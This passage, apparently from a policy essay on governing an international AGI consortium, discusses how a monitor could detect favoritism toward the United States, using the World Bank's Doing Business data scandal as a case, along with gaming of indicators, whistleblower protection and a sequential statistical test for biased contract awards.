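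A monitor can also be biased against the dominant member. The other eight founders would gain bargaining power from a finding of American interference, and they could appoint a monitor likely to reach one. The United States should therefore have the same data as the monitor and the right to publish its own analysis.

Staff also need protection, since they often notice irregularities first. Members of the *Doing Business* team told WilmerHale that they made changes they knew to be wrong because they feared for their jobs. One manager had told a meeting that he had contacts in the ethics office and would learn of any complaint. Staff on short contracts were the most afraid, and some of them needed the job to stay in the United States. Foreign engineers at an American site would also depend on their jobs to stay in the country, so they should be able to report to the monitor without going through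 the consortium's management, and the other founders should promise them work if they lose their visas.

### Secrecy, gaming and anticipation

Many decisions in an AGI project would have real security reasons that few people could see, but the monitor can still count how often officials give secret reasons. If they do so for 10 percent of the holds on American institutions and 40 percent of the holds on others, the gap needs explaining, though it might have an innocent cause such as a spy ring in one country. Cleared reviewers from at least three founders could then read a random sample of the secret reasons.

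Once managers know the indicators, they can improve the numbers without changing their behavior. Suppose the United States and the other members each request 100 blocks of 1,000 computing hours, and managers approve 60 of the American requests and 50 of the others. Managers then invite 40 more requests of 10 hours each from the other members and approve them all. The other members' approval rate rises to 90 of 140, or 64 percent, which is higher than the American rate, but they still receive only about 50 percent of the hours they requested. The monitor should therefore report hours as well as counts, and choose some of its checks at random each quarter.

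Marking up technical scores is a subtler form of gaming because it corrupts the benchmark. To counter it, outsiders can rescore a random sample of requests without knowing who applied. If two scorers' marks for the same request typically differ by about 10 points out of 100, rescoring 100 American requests and 100 others would detect an average markup of 4 points with 80 percent power, and a check of that size is small enough to repeat every year.

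Influence is harder to detect when staff anticipate what a powerful member wants. Jim Yong Kim, the World Bank's president when China's data were changed, told WilmerHale that aides may have taken his wish to be informed about China's rank as an instruction to improve it. Machen and colleagues found no proof that he ordered illegitimate changes, and thought it likely that his aides acted on what they believed he wanted. There were emails and meetings to find in that case, but staff who have worked with a powerful member for years may know what it wants without either.

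When managers adjust small decisions to what they expect a great power to want, the effect still shows in the pooled figures, because the tests measure outcomes rather than messages. In major decisions, such anticipation may leave no evidence. If managers never propose a six-month pause because they assume Washington would refuse, there is no request to log and no vote to compare with anyone's position. Requiring the technical staff to file their preferred option first would expose some of these omissions, unless the staff censor themselves too.

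### Keeping up with the technology

*Doing Business 2018* appeared in October 2017. According to the World Bank, staff reported irregularities in its data internally in June 2020, and the Bank disclosed them publicly that August (*Doing Business data irregularities statement*, 2020). The board released the inquiry's findings in September 2021, almost four years after the report was published (*Statement on release of investigation into data irregularities in Doing Business*, 2021). The World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report* examined the controls from data collection onward, but only after the problem had surfaced. The evaluation of the IMF's 2010 loan to Greece came out in 2016.

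On 30 November 2026 the British government proposed a charter for the G20 countries that would include evaluation of AI models by independent experts. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* points out that a new model may take months to develop, while international agreements take longer. If a monitor reports only once a year, the decisive model could be developed and superseded between two reports.

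A statistical test can detect bias sooner if it is designed for continuous checking. The monitor looks at contracts for which an American and a foreign bid score equally, where each side should win half the time. It keeps a running total, adding 0.34 for every American win and subtracting 0.51 for every loss. These amounts reflect how likely each result is if Americans win 70 percent of such contests, compared with 50 percent. If the total reaches 2.77, the monitor raises an alarm. If it falls to −1.56, the monitor concludes that there is no favoritism of that size and starts again. The error rates for each round are about the same as before, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real bias. Nine American wins in a row would be enough for an alarm. If the bias is real, the test needs about 25 contests on average, compared with 37 for a test with a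 fixed number of contests.

Even 25 contests may take a year to accumulate. The most timely checks need no sample, such as counting the parties that could obtain the parts of the key, testing the kill switches and blocking major decisions from taking effect until their files are complete.

The slower statistics would matter most when the members renegotiate. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members used a similar renegotiation to cut the American share of the votes and end Comsat's management. A log covering the whole interim period would give the other founders evidence to support similar demands, but the dominant member would have little reason to agree if it already controlled the AGI by then.
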